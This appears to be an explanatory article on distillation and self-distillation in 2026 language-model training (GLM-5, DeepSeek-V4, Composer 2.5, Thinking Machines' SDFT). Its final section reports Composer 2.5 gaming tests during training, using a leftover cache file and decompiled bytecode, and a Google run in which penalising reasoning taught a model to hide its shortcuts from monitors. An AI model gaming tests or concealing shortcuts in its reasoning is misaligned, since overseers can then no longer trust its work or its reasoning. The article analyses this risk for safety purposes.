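Developers use the word "distillation" for three practices, only one of which takes the training signal from the model being trained. In the oldest, a small model is trained on signals from a larger one. Hugging Face's July 2026 survey gives Google's Gemma 3 and the smaller Qwen3 models as examples. The smaller Qwen3 models generate their own answers, so the training text is on-policy, but they learn to match the predictions of larger, stronger Qwen models. Qwen's developers reported better results than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the GPU hours.

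In a newer practice, developers merge several specialist models into one general model. Reinforcement learning in one field tends to weaken skills from another, so they train a separate copy of the same base model for each field, then use on-policy distillation to train a single student from these specialists. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist goes through SFT and then GRPO, and the distillation replaces the mixed reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-V3.2. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten specialist teachers. The specialists are usually the same size as the student, so this resembles self-distillation, but each specialist has learned things from its own rewards that the student has not.

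Composer 2.5 is the only released model that Hugging Face lists as an example of self-distillation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company used the technique during reinforcement learning.

Two cases don't fit neatly into these groups. In *GLM-5* (2026), the teachers are earlier versions of the model being trained. DeepSeek-V4's developers also had the model judge its own answers, which is a self-generated signal but not distillation.

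| Model | Source of the signal | Stage | Self-generated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, smaller Qwen3 models | A larger model | Post-training | No |
| DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Specialists, usually from the same base model | After the specialists' own training | No |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The model's own verdicts | Reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check | Yes, with some human annotation |
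| GLM-5 | Earlier versions of the model | Final stage | Borderline |
| Composer 2.5 | The same model with a hint | During reinforcement learning | Yes, though the hint is extra information |

### Earlier versions as teachers

GLM-5's developers trained it in several stages, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for reasoning and for agent tasks, and a general stage for conversation and writing. They found that each new goal could erode skills from earlier stages. In the final stage, they therefore used the last checkpoint from each earlier stage as a teacher, with prompts taken from that teacher's reinforcement learning data.

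The student writes an answer, and each token gets the advantage

A = ln( teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token )

This has the same form as the self-distillation advantage, limited to the token the student wrote. Suppose the reasoning checkpoint gave a useful step a probability of 0.40 and later training cut it to 0.20. The advantage is ln 2, or +0.69, so the repair restores the step. If later training raised a better phrasing from 0.30 to 0.60, the advantage is −0.69, and the repair undoes an improvement.

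GLM-5's final repair stage needs only one answer per prompt because it does not compare answers within a group. It used a batch size of 1,024, while the reasoning stage used groups of 32 answers and a batch size of 32. If both batch sizes count prompts, then in each step both stages used 1,024 answers, but the final stage covered 32 times as many prompts.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls GLM-5's teacher "a memory of a previous training stage", and Hugging Face places it one step away from self-distillation. The difference matters for deployment behaviours such as expressing doubt. A self-teacher that has seen the solution may express less doubt, while an earlier checkpoint receives the same question as the student and can still express doubt as it did before. Lu's restoration experiment also used an earlier model as the teacher.

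The developers also removed the KL penalty from the reasoning stage to speed up learning. This took away one restraint on drift and may have left more to repair in the final stage.

GLM-5's developers report that its final stage "effectively mitigates capability regression", but in describing the stage they give no scores from before and after it and do not specify which behaviours recovered. The general stage had goals for correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks. Correctness included following instructions and avoiding invented facts, but the developers do not list refusals among these goals. If the final stage's prompts contained few harmful requests, the stage would have had little direct effect on how the model handles them.

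GLM-5's developers reported that when they optimised the model only on model-written responses, its style tended to become verbose, formulaic or less nuanced than skilled human writing. They added answers by human experts to counter this. They gave no measurements, but the observation fits Wen and colleagues' finding that safety training through a self-teacher made ordinary answers shorter and more formulaic. Since one model became wordier and the other gave shorter answers, length alone would be a poor test for this kind of loss.

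### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

For tasks that a program cannot check, such as writing, developers usually train a separate scoring model on human preferences. DeepSeek-V4's developers instead had the model score its own attempts against written rubrics, and used reinforcement learning to improve both its judgement and its answers.

DeepSeek's approach resembles Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model, with rubrics for each task and direct training in how to judge. DeepSeek reports "highly robust scoring" with few human annotations, but does not compare the model's scores with those of a separate judge. Such a comparison would need to include mistakes the model makes consistently, since a model judging its own outputs is most likely to miss those. The effect on refusals or admitted uncertainty would also depend on whether the rubrics reward them.

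### Correcting one step in an agent's work

Composer 2.5 is an agent that reads files, runs commands and calls other software tools over many turns. One attempt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end is even less informative than for a short answer.

Cursor therefore adds feedback at the point of the mistake. Sasha Rush, who works at the company, explained the technique in June 2026 in a clip from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Cursor's written account describes the following steps:

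1. The model works through a task, and the developers select a message in which it could have behaved better.
2. They insert a short hint about the desired behaviour into the context for that message.
3. Self-distillation, with the hint as privileged context, updates the student for that turn only. Reinforcement learning still applies to the whole attempt.

Cursor gives the example of a model calling a tool that doesn't exist. The model receives the error "Tool not found", then makes hundreds of valid calls and may still complete the task. One bad call barely affects the final reward. Under GRPO, a successful attempt would make everything in it more likely, including the bad call.

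When the student calls an unavailable tool, the hint is a reminder that lists the available ones. The hint lowers the teacher's probability for the unavailable tool and raises it for a valid replacement, so the student learns which tool to avoid and which to call instead.

A list of tools also reveals much less than a worked solution, so the teacher should be less likely to skip useful checks. If the faulty turn contains 200 of an attempt's 200,000 tokens, self-distillation applies a training signal directly to only 0.1% of the text. The update may still affect behaviour elsewhere, because it changes the model's weights.

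Cursor used the method for behaviours ranging from coding style to communication, where side effects may be harder to see. For example, a hint to write a shorter explanation could lead the teacher to leave out a warning or an admission of doubt. The student would then learn to omit these as well as to write shorter explanations.

Cursor says that Composer 2.5 follows complex instructions more reliably than Composer 2 and is more pleasant to work with. Both models started from Moonshot's openly available Kimi K2.5, but Composer 2.5 also had more difficult training tasks and 25 times as many synthetic ones, so the comparison does not show whether the hints caused the improvement. Cursor adds that existing benchmarks do not capture communication style well. It reports no test of the model with and without the hints, and no scores for refusals or calibrated confidence.

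The company also trains Composer on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a reward based on how users respond to the model's work. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with an outside signal, because the model generates the training text but does not judge it.

The use of these methods in production models is good evidence that they can run at scale and that companies consider them worth the cost. But it is weak evidence about whether models keep their behaviours, because a company can release a successful model even if one stage of its training did some harm. To measure that harm, a developer would need to test each deployment behaviour immediately before and after the stage, and compare the result with a run that skipped the stage.

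### Thinking Machines' warning about newer models

Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)* does include such a comparison, though for a training recipe rather than a released model. It is part of the documentation for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. The page warns that the recipe is "likely to work poorly out of the box" with the long-reasoning Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models unless developers regenerate the demonstrations for them.

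The original demonstrations were intended for Qwen2.5-style models, which do not reason at length before answering. Thinking Machines does not explain the problem, but a likely cause is that the self-teacher imitates the short reasoning in its prompt, and the student learns to do the same. Kaur and colleagues saw reasoning models lose accuracy in this way after OPSD. The recipe's default limit of 2,048 tokens per answer could worsen the problem by cutting off long reasoning.

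Thinking Machines tested the recipe on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using an option that converts the data to a format for reasoning models. It used LoRA to train the model on tool use and then on science. Before training, the model scored 61.86% on tool use and 46.35% on science.

| Method | Learning rate | Tool use after first stage | Tool use after second stage | Science after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
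| SFT | 0.0001 | 8.25% | 64.95% | 57.40% |
| SFT | 0.0005 | 67.01% | 68.04% | 63.71% |
| SFT | 0.001 | 69.07% | 8.25% | 64.69% |
| SDFT | 0.0001 | 63.92% | 61.86% | 56.80% |
| SDFT | 0.0005 | 65.98% | 61.86% | 63.51% |
| SDFT | 0.001 | 67.01% | 35.05% | 60.75% |

In the first stage, training on tool use with SFT lowered the science score by 9 to 17 points, while SDFT changed it by between −1.2 and +7.3 points. In the second stage, SFT at the middle learning rate matched or beat SDFT on both skills. At the highest learning rate, SDFT kept 52% of its first-stage tool-use score and SFT kept 12%.

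SDFT's retention is robust only at the two lower learning rates, although Thinking Machines calls it "robust across learning rates". The results fit Joshi and colleagues' view that models can also retain skills under SFT if the settings are well chosen, though SDFT seems less sensitive to the choice of settings.

Some of SFT's apparent forgetting may be a formatting problem. At the lowest learning rate, the SFT model's tool-use score was 8.25% after training on tool use, then rose to 64.95% after training only on science. Science questions are unlikely to have taught the model to call tools, so it probably already had the skill but wrote its calls in a form that the scoring program rejected. The same problem may explain the 8.25% score at the highest learning rate.

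Thinking Machines also ran the original SDFT code on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training it only on tool use. Four versions of SDFT scored 67.0% to 69.1% on tool use and SFT scored 66.0%, a difference of one to three questions on a 97-question test. On science, which was not part of the training, SFT scored 36.9% and SDFT scored 33.3% to 36.7%. Freezing the self-teacher or comparing only its 20 most likely tokens made little difference. SDFT therefore showed no retention advantage on this one measure, although Shenfeld and colleagues used a broader set of older benchmarks.

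### When training penalises the written reasoning

During training, Composer 2.5 found ways to pass tests without doing the intended work. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing programming interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with automated monitoring tools. Such monitoring is easier when a model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning, but Google found that training can remove the mention without removing the shortcut.

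Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

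During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

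Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, it would take 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in shortcut-related words is therefore a poor measure of how the model's behaviour changed. Counts of "wait" and "maybe" need similar care, because vocabulary can change much more than behaviour.

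Although the penalty was not a self-generated signal, the result bears on self-distillation and any other method that trains every token of a model's reasoning. Suppose a developer gives a self-teacher the hint "Do not use leftover cache files". The hint should make the teacher less likely to use such a file and less likely to write about using one. The student could learn not to write about the files more readily than it learns not to use them, and then use them without mentioning it.

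Nobody has reported testing whether SDFT, OPSD, SDPO or Cursor's hints make a model less likely to mention its shortcuts in its reasoning. Google avoids this risk by not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. A developer using self-distillation could similarly leave the reasoning out of the loss, as Wang and colleagues did in their main experiments. Training on the final response could still change the reasoning through the shared weights, so the developer would need to compare the shortcuts the model takes with the ones it mentions, before and after training.
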